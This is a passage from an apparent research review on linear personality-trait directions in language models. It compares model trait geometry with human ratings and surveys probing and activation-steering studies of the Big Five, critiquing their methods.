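This procedure could be circular because the researchers used the volunteers' ratings to choose characters for the prompts. For example, one prompt for cunning told the model to play Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, whom the volunteers had rated as extreme on that scale. If they also rated him as one of the most secretive characters, he would appear in the prompts for both traits. Anything the model associates with Baelish could then affect both directions and make them more similar. The model's table would resemble the human one partly because of how the characters were chosen.

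Geng and colleagues tested this by repeating the extraction with different prompts. On the 220 scales that worked with every prompt, the Mantel correlation was .775 when the prompt named both a character and the trait, .707 when it named only the character, and .635 when it named only the trait.

The correlation without names is still far beyond chance, so the choice of characters can't explain the whole match, but it may explain a good part of it. Based on the squared correlations, the human table accounts for 40% of the variance in the model's similarities without names and 60% with names.

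The names may have helped for a legitimate reason, by overcoming Qwen's reluctance to act out harmful traits. When the prompt gave only the trait, 18 of the 54 scales with a morally harmful end had too few usable responses for that end. But naming only the character also worked better than naming only the trait, as we would expect if the directions had picked up knowledge about particular characters. Using characters who don't appear in the quiz would help separate these explanations. For now, .635 is the safer estimate, though it leaves out scales for some of the most harmful traits.

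However, the directions capture more than the individual characters used to compute them. Directions computed for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of .595, compared with .003 for directions for different traits.

### Reading characters from their lines

Geng and colleagues also tested the directions on Wikiquote dialogue from 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. The dialogue contained almost no explicit trait words. They ran each character's lines through Qwen, averaged the activations, and correlated the average with each of the 385 directions. This gave each character a personality profile, which they compared with the volunteers' ratings.

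The median correlation between a character's two profiles was .328, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. On the 195 scales whose rows had matched best in the earlier comparison, the median rose to .403. On these scales, the correlation for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* was .77.

The significance test for this result shuffled the traits but not the characters, so a method that gave every character the same typical profile could pass it. The good fits include both heroes and villains, which makes this less likely, but comparing each profile with the ratings of other characters would test it more directly. Some of the lines are famous, so Qwen's activations may also reflect information about the characters from its training data.

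The failures suggest that the directions reflect how a character talks. Little John from *Robin Hood* had a correlation of −.51 because his blunt lines came across as cold and selfish, while the volunteers saw him as a warm companion.

### Competence and warmth

Principal component analysis of the 385 directions produces two large components, which explain 37% and 22% of the variance. The third explains less than 10%. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, precise–vague and diligent–lazy load highly on the first component, while warm–cold, forgiving–vengeful and joyful–miserable load highly on the second.

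In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pair of dimensions in people's judgments of trait words. One ran from socially good to socially bad, and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Psychologists now usually call these dimensions warmth and competence. *Artificial Impressions* (2025), a study of how language models form impressions, defines warmth as a person's perceived intent and competence as their ability to act on it. The labels fit Qwen's components only loosely, since joyfulness is a mood rather than an intention.

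Competence is the largest component in Qwen, whereas people tend to give more weight to warmth. This difference may not mean much, because a component's size depends partly on how many of the 385 scales relate to it.

The volunteers' ratings have a comparable structure. *Ousiometrics* (2021) analyzed ratings from the same quiz and found that the first dimension runs from fool to hero and the second from angel to demon. Heroes and demons lie at right angles rather than opposite each other, which makes sense if a villain can be as capable as a hero. Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026) report in *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* that the first six dimensions account for 74.6% of the variance, so people's impressions of characters have more than two dimensions.

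The same is true of Qwen's directions. When Geng and colleagues removed the competence component from all of them, the Mantel correlation with the human table was still .614. They don't report what happens when both leading components are removed. It takes 21 components to reach 90% of the variance. They also calculated the participation ratio, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the components:

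participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the variance of one component. Five components with equal variance would give a ratio of 5, and Qwen's value is 5.16. Its closeness to 5 is not evidence for the Big Five, because the ratio depends only on the variances, regardless of what the components mean.

### Two axes and five traits

Five traits can have distinct directions even when two axes dominate, because each axis can capture what several traits have in common. Suppose that the directions for extraversion and agreeableness both have length 1, and that both extend .7 along the warmth axis and .3 along the competence axis. Then .7² + .3² = .58 of each direction's squared length lies in the plane of the two axes, and the other .42 lies outside it. If the outside parts are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the two directions is .58. Their projections onto the plane are identical,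 but a probe could still use the outside parts to tell the traits apart.

Psychologists also describe people at several levels of detail. In five studies with 7,972 participants, Koch, Smith and colleagues validated a model with two broad axes, one split into friendliness and morality and the other into ability and assertiveness. Big Five extraversion includes both sociability and assertiveness, so it draws on both axes.

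The type of data also matters. The Big Five come mostly from people's ratings of themselves or people they know. Fiction contains many heroes, villains and fools, so its characters probably differ more in goodness and ability than ordinary people do.

These results don't show that Qwen's directions contain the Big Five. The two leading components leave 41% of the variance unexplained, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the five traits appear in the remaining variance or after rotation.

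### Questionnaires from 272 students

Hsu and colleagues used data from 272 Taiwanese university students who had answered seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese, including a ten-item Big Five test and measures of empathy, mood, loneliness and life satisfaction. The 114 items form 16 subscales, so the human table has 120 pairs of subscales.

The researchers studied 14 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, half of them base models and half instruct models, which have also had post-training. To find a direction for loneliness, for example, they gave a model two versions of a prompt containing a fictional person's answers to all 114 items. The loneliness items had the highest possible answers in one version and the lowest in the other, and the remaining answers were random. The model then answered open questions, such as how this person spends a weekend.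 The direction was the difference between the model's mean activations for the two versions.

This method avoids the circularity of the character names, because random answers can't carry over correlations from the students' data. But it may mishandle reverse-keyed items. One of the two items for each Big Five trait is reverse-keyed, and the description of the method doesn't mention reversing any answers. If the researchers gave both items the highest value, the person meant to be extraverted would have claimed to be both outgoing and reserved.

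The Mantel correlation was .66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, .42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and .37 for Llama 8B Instruct. The smaller instruct models showed almost no match, possibly because their directions were too unreliable. No base model exceeded .14. It is unclear whether base models lack this arrangement or are just worse at playing a person described by questionnaire answers.

The best result is somewhat inflated because Hsu and colleagues picked the layer with the strongest match for each model. Under a fixed rule that takes the layer nearest 60% of the model's depth, the correlation fell to .51 for Qwen 14B Instruct and .29 for Qwen 7B Instruct. Controlling for the similarity of the item texts changed the correlation by less than .03 in every model, so similar wording is not the main explanation for the match.

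Both studies include Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached .765 with fictional characters but at most .42 with the students. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to a single cause. It may be partly because ratings of fictional characters reflect shared ideas about which traits belong together, which a language model can learn from text. How loneliness and empathy vary among Taiwanese students depends more on the students themselves.

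### Exaggerated correlations

Hsu and colleagues also examined the models' answers. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model fill in the other questionnaires as that student. After repeating this for all the students and questionnaires, they calculated the correlations between subscales in the models' answers and compared them with the human correlations.

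The larger models reproduced the human pattern fairly well, with a correlation of .81 for Qwen 14B Instruct, but they exaggerated it. A regression predicting the model's correlations from the human ones had a slope of 1.53 for Qwen 14B Instruct, so two pairs whose human correlations differ by .2 would differ by about .3 in the model. Qwen 0.5B Instruct had a slope of 0.52, so it understated the differences.

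*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) had already reported this exaggeration in models that predicted other questionnaires from Big Five answers, and called it structural amplification. One explanation is that the models leave out noise. People answer somewhat inconsistently, which weakens the correlations between their scores. Psychologists estimate the correlation without this noise by dividing by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities:

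corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(α₁ × α₂)

Correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of .40 between scales with reliabilities of .8 and .7 to .40 / √.56, or about .53. If the model correlations differ from the human ones only because they lack measurement noise, plotting them against the corrected human correlations should give a slope of about 1.

According to Hsu and colleagues, the earlier study found corrected slopes near 1. Their own corrected slopes were between 1.19 and 1.39 for models with at least seven billion parameters, which suggests genuine exaggeration. However, they calculated these slopes from seven whole questionnaires, one of which combines positive and negative moods. With all 16 subscales, the corrected slopes are between 0.62 and 0.92, which no longer indicates exaggeration.

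They blame the two-item Big Five subscales, because reliability estimates for such short scales are often too low, which makes the correction too strong. With only the five most reliable subscales, the slopes are between 1.22 and 1.36, but this leaves just ten pairs. The larger models clearly exaggerate the observed correlations, but it isn't settled whether this is only because they leave out noise.

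The models also tend to predict weak positive correlations between subscales that are unrelated in the students' answers. A general bias toward higher numbers could produce this.

### Predicting the answers from activations

Next, Hsu and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations just before the model answered, to predict how the student had answered the item. They then correlated the predicted scores and calculated the slope against the human table, as they had done for the model's own answers.

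| Model | Match of directions (Mantel *r*) | Slope for the model's answers | Slope for the probe's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B Instruct | .03 | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | .42 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | .66 | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 14B Base | .13 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | .37 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B Base | −.06 | 1.00 | 1.63 |

Across nine models, the probe slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77, even though some of the models understated the correlations in their answers. These results are not enough to conclude that all of the models exaggerate human correlations internally and that the smaller ones lose part of that exaggeration before the output.

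A control with synthetic data makes that conclusion doubtful. The researchers generated scores for 272 artificial people from the human correlations, converted them into long vectors with random weights, added noise, and trained the same kind of probe. A perfect method would recover a slope of 1, but the probe gave about 1.05 with little noise and about 1.5 with a lot. When the signal for one trait is weak, the probe partly relies on signals for correlated traits, which makes the predicted scores too similar across traits.

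Hsu and colleagues estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it, leaving remainders that ranged from −0.09 for Qwen 3B Instruct to 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct. These remainders are rough because the noise estimates came from the contrastive directions, not the probes. Still, models with larger remainders also exaggerated more in their answers (r = .88).

The probes reveal little about how the models arrange traits. Their predictions matched the human table at .73 or higher in all nine models, including Qwen 3B Instruct, whose directions barely matched it. The researchers trained the probes on the students' real answers, so the human correlations were part of the training data. The prompt also contained the student's answers to another questionnaire, so a probe could recover those answers from the activations and learn by itself how they relate to the other scales. Training the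 same regression directly on the answers, without a language model, would show how much the activations add.

### Whether the models use this geometry

Geng and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they state that a geometry matching human ratings doesn't establish that the model uses it. For example, the directions could be a by-product of how Qwen represents writing styles and play no role in how it infers one trait from another.

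Hsu and colleagues steered the model by adding a direction for each subscale just before it answered an item, then measured how the expected answer changed on every subscale. If the model used human-like geometry, steering toward loneliness should also lower life satisfaction, to the extent that the two are related in people.

In Llama 8B Instruct, the pattern of changes correlated with the human table at .28 (p = .009), but this experiment used directions from a regression on the students' scores. Difference-of-means directions, the kind whose geometry the paper had compared with the students' data, gave a correlation of only .14 (p = .216). Another run with the same model was also weaker, and the effects did not grow consistently with model size. The steering coefficients were small and not adjusted to the size of the activations, so the interventions may have been too weak to reveal an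 effect.

Across the 14 models, those with more human-like geometry exaggerated the students' correlations more in their answers (r = .68). This held mainly among instruct models, since the correlation was only .17 in the seven base models. Qwen 14B Base had a slope of 1.28 even though its directions hardly resembled the human table. Either a model can reproduce human correlations without this geometry, or the method failed to find the geometry in the base model.

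A stronger test would change the angle between two directions, such as those for loneliness and life satisfaction, while changing as little else in the model as possible. If the model uses that angle, its predictions of one trait from the other should change accordingly.

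## Reading and steering Big Five traits with linear directions

Researchers can measure how well a model's trait directions match human ratings without changing anything inside the model. Others take one trait at a time, find its direction, and test whether the direction predicts the trait in new text and whether adding it to the model's activations changes what the model writes. They have done this for the Big Five in models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. Reading the traits is easy in all of these models. Steering results vary much more, and a good part of the variation comes from how each team extracted and applied its vectors.

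### An early attempt with 179 traits

In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) found directions for 179 traits, from "introverted" to "sadistic", in Llama 3 8B. For each trait, they wrote a system prompt that told the model to act it out. Using 1,500 everyday requests, they recorded the activations at layer 18 with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt. The trait direction was the difference between the average activations under the two prompts.

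Their intervention differs from ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every activation. They replaced the activation's component along the direction with a fixed value:

new activation = a − (a · r)r + αpr

Here a is the old activation, r is the trait direction (which must have length 1), and p is the average projection onto r of the activations recorded with the trait prompt. With α = 1, every activation moves to the trait text's average position along r. Allbert and colleagues found that α had to be between 1.3 and 1.4, because lower values barely changed the text and higher ones garbled it.

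In one of their sample responses, the model gives shy, stammering advice on entering a new market. They did not score any responses for personality, so we don't know how often the method worked or how strong the effect was.

They also ran a principal component analysis of the 179 directions. The first component runs from "neglectful" and "uninterested" to "strategic thinker" and "planner", and the second from "amiable" and "outgoing" to "loner" and "unsympathetic". These look a lot like the competence and warmth components that Geng and colleagues later found in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct.

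Comparing every trait with neutral text produces directions that all include whatever distinguishes playing a character from answering normally, so even "introverted" and "extroverted" share a component. Most later studies remove it by subtracting one end of a trait from the other.

### Big Five scores for 406 characters

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used numerical trait scores instead of contrasting the two ends of a trait. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. The model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" when answering as Tony Soprano from *The Sopranos*, and strongly agreed when answering as Logan Roy from *Succession*. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as its description.

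Frising and Balcells then put each description in a prompt, followed by one of ten questions. Personality should affect the answers to some questions, such as a request to describe a difficult decision, but not others, such as a question about the primary colors. At every layer, they recorded the activation of the prompt's last token and the average activations over the prompt and the answer. For each trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, fitted a linear regression that predicts the score, and used its weights as the trait direction. Averaging removes some of the characters' peculiarities, but it leaves few data points. A ten-item scale has 41 possible scores, whereas an activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers. With so many more weights than data points, a regression can fit the scores perfectly even if the direction is meaningless, so the directions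 need to be tested on new material.

For that test, Frising and Balcells gave the model adjectives from the high and low ends of each trait and projected the last token's activation onto that trait's direction. The directions separated the two groups cleanly, and best in the middle to late layers. Frising and Balcells show this with ROC curves, which plot the share of high-end adjectives above each possible cutoff against the share of low-end adjectives above it.

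This is a fairly lenient test of decoding, because a direction that captures only the meaning of the words could pass it. The test also doesn't measure how accurately the directions would predict a new character's score. And the directions predict scores that Llama supplied, which may differ from the ratings readers and viewers would give. The characters come from the same online quiz that Geng and colleagues used, so one could check Llama's scores against the volunteers' ratings.

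### Forced choices and open answers

Frising and Balcells steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations of the prompt's last token at all layers. When the coefficient was above 0.4 or below −0.4, the model wrote gibberish.

They tested extraversion with a list of ten statements, five extraverted ("I make friends easily") and five introverted ("I have little to say"), and asked the model to choose the five that fit it best. Half of the statements also appeared in the questionnaire used to produce the scores. Directions computed from activations averaged over the prompt worked best. As the coefficient rose, the model's choices shifted from introverted statements to extraverted ones in a few uneven steps. Directions computed from the answers were less reliable, and those computed from the last token failed.

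The last failure is the most informative because the last-token directions had separated the adjectives cleanly. In the same model and with the same kind of regression, they worked well for reading a trait but not for steering it.

Steering also stopped working when the system prompt described an extraverted character, so the model chose extraverted statements regardless of the steering coefficient. Frising and Balcells noticed little change in the answers to open-ended questions, such as how to deal with an unhappy customer, but they inspected the answers without scoring them. They suggest that natural-language instructions may override steering, and that a customer service scenario could act as such an instruction.

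Where the vector was added may also matter. Adding it to the last token of the prompt can change a choice that the model makes almost immediately, but it can affect the many later tokens of a long answer only indirectly.

### Why a good predictor can steer badly

In the toy example in the first section, a probe and a difference of means pointed in different directions, and such a mismatch can determine whether steering works. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The later layers use the first to set how outgoing the text will be. The second records whether the prompt mentions parties, and no later layer uses it. In outgoing passages, the first number is 2 higher on average and the second is 1 higher, so the difference of means is (2, 1).

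Now suppose that the first number also varies a lot for other reasons, with a variance of 4, while the second is much steadier, with a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The general formula is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_high − μ_low)

where w is the probe's direction, μ_high and μ_low are the two averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group.

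The probe relies mostly on the second number because it is the cleaner sign of an outgoing passage. Steering with the probe's direction therefore mostly changes the second number, which has no effect on the text. A push of length 1 raises the first number by 0.89 along the difference of means, but by 0.12 along the probe's direction. A probe can even give weight to a number that has the same average in both groups, if subtracting it cancels noise in another number.

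The difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of text, so it is more likely to include the part that affects behavior, but steering with it may change other things too.

*The Steerable Self*, presented at ICML 2026, compared these methods for the Big Five in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Adding the difference of means worked most consistently, with larger coefficients producing larger changes in the trait. It worked toward both ends of the traits and raised an LLM judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither steering with a probe's direction nor directional ablation shifted behavior reliably, although both peaked at the same layers as the difference of means.

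Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a direction, which sets its projection to zero. It has no coefficient to vary, and a projection of zero isn't necessarily the low end of a trait. So it's unsurprising that ablation can't move a trait both ways, and this failure is weaker evidence about the directions than the probes' failure is.

In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta seems to describe the same experiments, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence. She adds that steering worked most reliably for agreeableness and extraversion, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction.

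The gap between the methods isn't always this large. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and measured the highest trait score each method reached while average coherence stayed at or above 75 out of 100. The difference of means reached 41.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, 64.0 in Qwen3-8B and 68.2 in Gemma-3-4B. A direction trained to separate the two kinds of text reached 31.7, 58.6 and 50.2, so it was less effective in every model but still effective.

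Probes can also go wrong when a researcher steers several traits at once, because the first vector moves the activations away from those the other probes were trained on. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) proposes training each new probe on activations that earlier steering has already shifted, and reports controlling several Big Five traits this way. A probe's direction is riskier for steering, but it doesn't always fail. When Hsu and colleagues steered Llama 8B, regression directions reproduced the human pattern somewhat better than differences of means.

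### Six kinds of vector in 14 models

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) reports the broadest comparison for the Big Five, using 14 instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

For each trait, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write short first-person statements and kept 500 that express the trait and 500 that express its opposite. They then recorded activations in two ways. In the first, they asked the model whether a statement described it and filled in "Yes" or "No" as its answer. In the second, they used the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and filled in the statement as the answer.

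They trained four probes on the yes/no activations, varying the regularization (a penalty on large weights) and whether the probe had a constant term. They also computed a difference of means from each kind of activation, giving six vectors in total.

Activations are much larger in some layers than in others, so Blas and colleagues used half the difference of means as the unit to make a coefficient mean the same thing at every layer. In the three-number example from the first section, the outgoing average was (3, 2, 3) and the withdrawn average was (1, 1, 1). Half the difference is (1, 0.5, 1), and adding it once to the midpoint, (2, 1.5, 2), gives the outgoing average. In a layer where all the numbers were 100 times larger, the vector would also be 100 times longer, so a coefficient of 1 would still cover the distance from the midpoint to the average. Blas and colleagues scaled the probe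 vectors in a similar way, by the distance from the probe's boundary to the average.

They raised the coefficient in whole steps until the text was no longer fluent, for example when its average fluency score fell below 95% of the unsteered level. The scores came from a small classifier trained on judgments of grammatical acceptability. Earlier researchers had often tried only a few coefficients, so they could have missed the best one if it was far outside the range they tried.

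At each step, the models answered a 120-item Big Five questionnaire and a set of open-ended situational questions, such as what they would do if they saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. Their answers to the open-ended questions began with "I would" and continued for up to 64 tokens.

The difference of means from the statements had the strongest effect on the situational answers in 89.5% of comparisons. None of the four probes won more than 2.1%. On the questionnaire, the gap was smaller, with 47.3% for the statement vector and between 19.1% and 27.7% for the probes. (Ties count as a win for each method, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.)

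The type of activation explains this result better than the type of vector (difference of means or probe), because the difference of means from the yes/no activations won only 1.2% of the situational comparisons, no better than the probes. Blas and colleagues mention both vector type and activation type as possible reasons, since a probe's regularization can distort its direction and the statement activations contain the meaning of a whole sentence.

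The researchers had trained the probes only on yes/no activations because these were so easy to classify. In a preliminary test across several sets of traits, probes trained on yes/no activations always reached perfect accuracy, while probes trained on statement activations did so in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers attribute the perfect accuracy to the words "Yes" and "No". A probe that relies on these words can classify every example without using anything about extraversion or agreeableness, so adding its direction may have little effect on what the model would do about the dog.

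The scoring may also have favored the statement vectors, because the classifier that rated the answers during this search was trained on the same 1,000 statements. An intervention that made the answers resemble those statements would score high, even if it changed the style of the answers more than the choices they described.

### Steering compared with prompting

Blas and colleagues compared steering with the best vectors from the search to Personality Prompting, an established method that describes the desired personality in the prompt. For this comparison, they used GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of their own classifier.

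Their overall measure averages the following quantity over the five traits:

(score when raising the trait) + 6 − (score when lowering it)

Scores run from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 10. A method that changes nothing gets 6 because the two scores are equal. Subtracting 6 gives the average distance between the high and low ends, which is at most 4 points.

| Model | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
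| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.5 | 9.0 |

Steering did better than prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4% of the total score. These percentages understate the differences because the total includes 6 points that every method gets automatically. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, steering moved the traits by 2.5 points on average, nearly twice as much as prompting, which moved them by 1.3. All three exceptions were Gemma models, and in the smallest of them steering almost never worked.

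Steering had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose the layer and coefficient for each trait by searching for the best results on the situational questions. An earlier study that shares two authors with this one had found that prompting worked better. Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal to their wider search and calibrated units. This is plausible, but testing the chosen settings on new questions would strengthen the case.

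Combining prompting and steering worked better than either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. The prompt and the vector pushed in the same direction, so this result doesn't show which would have the stronger effect if they pushed in opposite directions. It is therefore compatible with the result from Llama 3.3 70B, where a character description in the prompt canceled the effect of steering.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vectors were differences of means at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 was the judge. On Big Five traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting scored 87.9. On public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate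 someone.

This explanation fits the public figures well, but the ranking of the other behaviors is less certain. When the researchers tested different coefficients, personality traits reached lower peaks than stock characters such as pirates. In the final comparison, personality traits scored higher, 90.8 to 67.1. The researchers don't explain the reversal.

Steering in their experiments also made the answers less coherent and less relevant to the question, which makes a high trait score less useful. Averaged over all 50 behaviors, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering and at least 78.6 with prompting.

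### How steered traits vary together

Blas and colleagues next examined how steering one trait affects the other four. For every model except the smallest Gemma, they steered each trait at its best layer, using ten evenly spaced coefficients from zero to the best value.

The steered trait's score usually changed roughly linearly. In 89% of the 130 tests, a linear fit explained at least 85% of the variance in that score. Only 41% of the trends in the other traits met the same standard.

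To measure cross-trait spillover, the researchers correlated the steered trait's scores with those of every other trait across the ten coefficients. They averaged the correlations for raising and lowering the trait, then took the mean absolute value over all pairs of traits. This mean was, for example, .7 in Gemma-3-12B and .4 in Qwen3-8B.

They describe this number as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but a correlation doesn't measure how far a trait moves. If openness rises from 2 to 5 while extraversion rises in step with it from 3 to 3.3, their correlation is 1, though extraversion moved only a tenth as far. They also included only trends for which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variance, and any two traits that follow the steering coefficient that closely must have a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative. So we can tell from these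 numbers that other traits often change steadily during steering, but not by how much.

The signs of the correlations are more useful. In people, the Big Five tend to form two broader groups, which psychologists call the Big Two: stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). Blas and colleagues checked four pairs of traits in each of the 13 models.

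| Pair and expected relation | Models that match |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness, positive | 10 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness, negative | 9 of 13 |
| Extraversion and openness, positive | 4 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness, negative | 1 of 13 |

No model matched on all four pairs, and the researchers conclude that the patterns depart from the Big Two. But their criterion is strict, because a pair counts as a match only if the correlation has the expected sign in all four tests, which raise and lower each of the two traits. Random, independent signs would produce a match in one case out of 16. The actual rate was 24 out of 52, or 46%, so the steered models partly agree with the human pattern, mostly in how agreeableness relates to conscientiousness and neuroticism.

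These correlations come from the models' answers and don't measure the angles between the directions. Some of them could arise because a judge or classifier gives pleasant answers higher scores on several traits. A small angle between two directions is only one possible cause of spillover.

### Choosing the layer

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layers where statements that match a Big Five trait are easiest to tell apart from statements that don't. They ran both kinds of statement through Llama3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and kept the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers. They then reduced the activations to a few principal components and measured how well the two groups separated.

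Separation was clearest in the final third of the layers. In Llama, the silhouette score rose from .58 at layer 1 to .79 at layer 31 for extraversion, and from .50 to .79 for agreeableness. The distance between the groups grew from about 0.4 to more than 27, but activations generally get larger in later layers, so the silhouette scores are a better guide. Even at layer 1 the groups were fairly distinct, which suggests that some of the separation comes from the words in the statements.

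Steering usually works best before the last layers. In most of the models that Blas and colleagues tested, it peaked near the middle layers. Allbert and colleagues chose layer 18 of Llama 3 8B, and *The Steerable Self* describes its directions as well organized in early to middle layers. A change in the last layers leaves the model little computation to turn the trait into a different answer, even if those layers separate the statements clearly. Cintas and colleagues note that their findings are correlational and that showing any causal role would require editing the activations.

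Many researchers use the same layer for every trait and prompt. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) criticizes this practice. A fixed layer may be a poor choice for some traits. But when researchers search over every layer, trait and coefficient, the best combination may have done well by luck, which they can check by testing it on new questions. Frising and Balcells saw no systematic difference between layers in Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice may matter less in some models.

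### Tokens, coefficients and fluency

Blas and colleagues compared adding the steering vector to every generated token with adding it to every second, third or fourth one. Changing every token had the strongest effect in all the models they analyzed, followed by changing every second token. This supports the idea that Frising and Balcells saw little effect in open-ended answers partly because they changed only one token.

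The coefficients in different studies aren't comparable, since each team multiplies something different.

| Study | Model | Layer | What the coefficient multiplies | Useful values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allbert and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 18 | Average projection of trait text | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | All | Regression weights | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | Difference of means | Low to moderate, in a range of 1 to 20 |
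| Blas and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B, openness | 26 | Half the difference of means | Up to 8 |

Even within one study, the same coefficient can have different effects on different traits. Jin and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the trait score at several strengths and fitting a curve that never decreases. To get a score of 60, they looked up the strength at which the curve reaches 60. In Qwen3-8B, target sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions. They changed the activations with a trained network instead of a fixed vector, but the same calibration would work for an ordinary steering coefficient.

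Bas and Novak found that trait scores rise with the coefficient, peak and then fall, because a model that writes nonsense no longer expresses any trait clearly. Coherence and relevance declined throughout this increase in the coefficient. Blas and colleagues report nearly straight lines, which don't contradict this finding because they measured each trait only up to its best coefficient.

Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−.045) across 50 behaviors between how much the positive and negative examples differed and how easy a behavior was to steer. Larger datasets did help with a vegan persona, where vectors computed from more examples could be applied at higher coefficients before the quality of the text collapsed.

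Some quality measures can miss a lot of the damage from steering. Blas and colleagues used a fluency classifier that checks whether sentences are acceptable English. In one demonstration, they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward sadism for part of an essay about *Finding Nemo*. The sentences are grammatical, but Nemo's father becomes a villain who enjoys his son's suffering. A judge of relevance or accuracy would object to this essay.

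### Scoring a model from its activations

Trait directions can also be used to measure a model's usual personality without steering it. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do this by locating the model's neutral responses between the two ends of a trait. They prompt a model to show the trait, to avoid it, and to answer neutrally, and average the activations for each condition. The position of the neutral average is

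c = (v_neutral · v_trait) / (v_trait · v_trait)

where v_trait runs from the low average to the high average, and v_neutral runs from the low average to the neutral one. The method limits c to values from 0 to 1. An LLM judge scores only the high and low responses, and the model's trait score is

low score + c × (high score − low score)

In the three-number example, v_trait is (2, 1, 2). If the neutral average is (2, 1, 2) as well, v_neutral is (1, 0, 1) and c is 4/9. If the judge scores the withdrawn responses 10 and the outgoing ones 90, the model's extraversion score is 10 + (4/9 × 80), or about 46.

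Ma and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-v0.1-Instruct with ten sets of differently worded prompts. They compared their method with two questionnaires and with an LLM judge that scored open-ended answers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of Qwen's scores across the ten sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | Activations |
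|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

The scores from activations varied least for every trait and model. Their advantage over judged answers was large for extraversion but negligible for agreeableness.

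Stable scores can still be wrong. A method that gave every model a score of 50 would have no variation. Part of the stability may come from the procedure, because the judge scores only responses that strongly show or avoid the trait, and those scores may change little when the prompts are reworded. The four methods also disagree about Qwen's extraversion by as much as 24 points, and we can't tell from the small standard deviation which of them is right.

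The neutral average may also lie far from the line between the two ends, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. For example, responses in which the model acts out a trait may share a theatrical style that neutral responses lack. The formula uses only the position along the line, so two models could get the same score even if one's neutral average is close to the line and the other's is far from it. Reporting the distance from the line along with the score would show how well a single direction describes the model.

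## How far Big Five directions overlap and affect one another

A company might want to make a model more outgoing without making it careless or anxious. Whether steering can do that depends partly on the angles between the trait directions. The Big Five traits are correlated in people, so perpendicular directions are not the obvious standard for a model.

### Correlations in people

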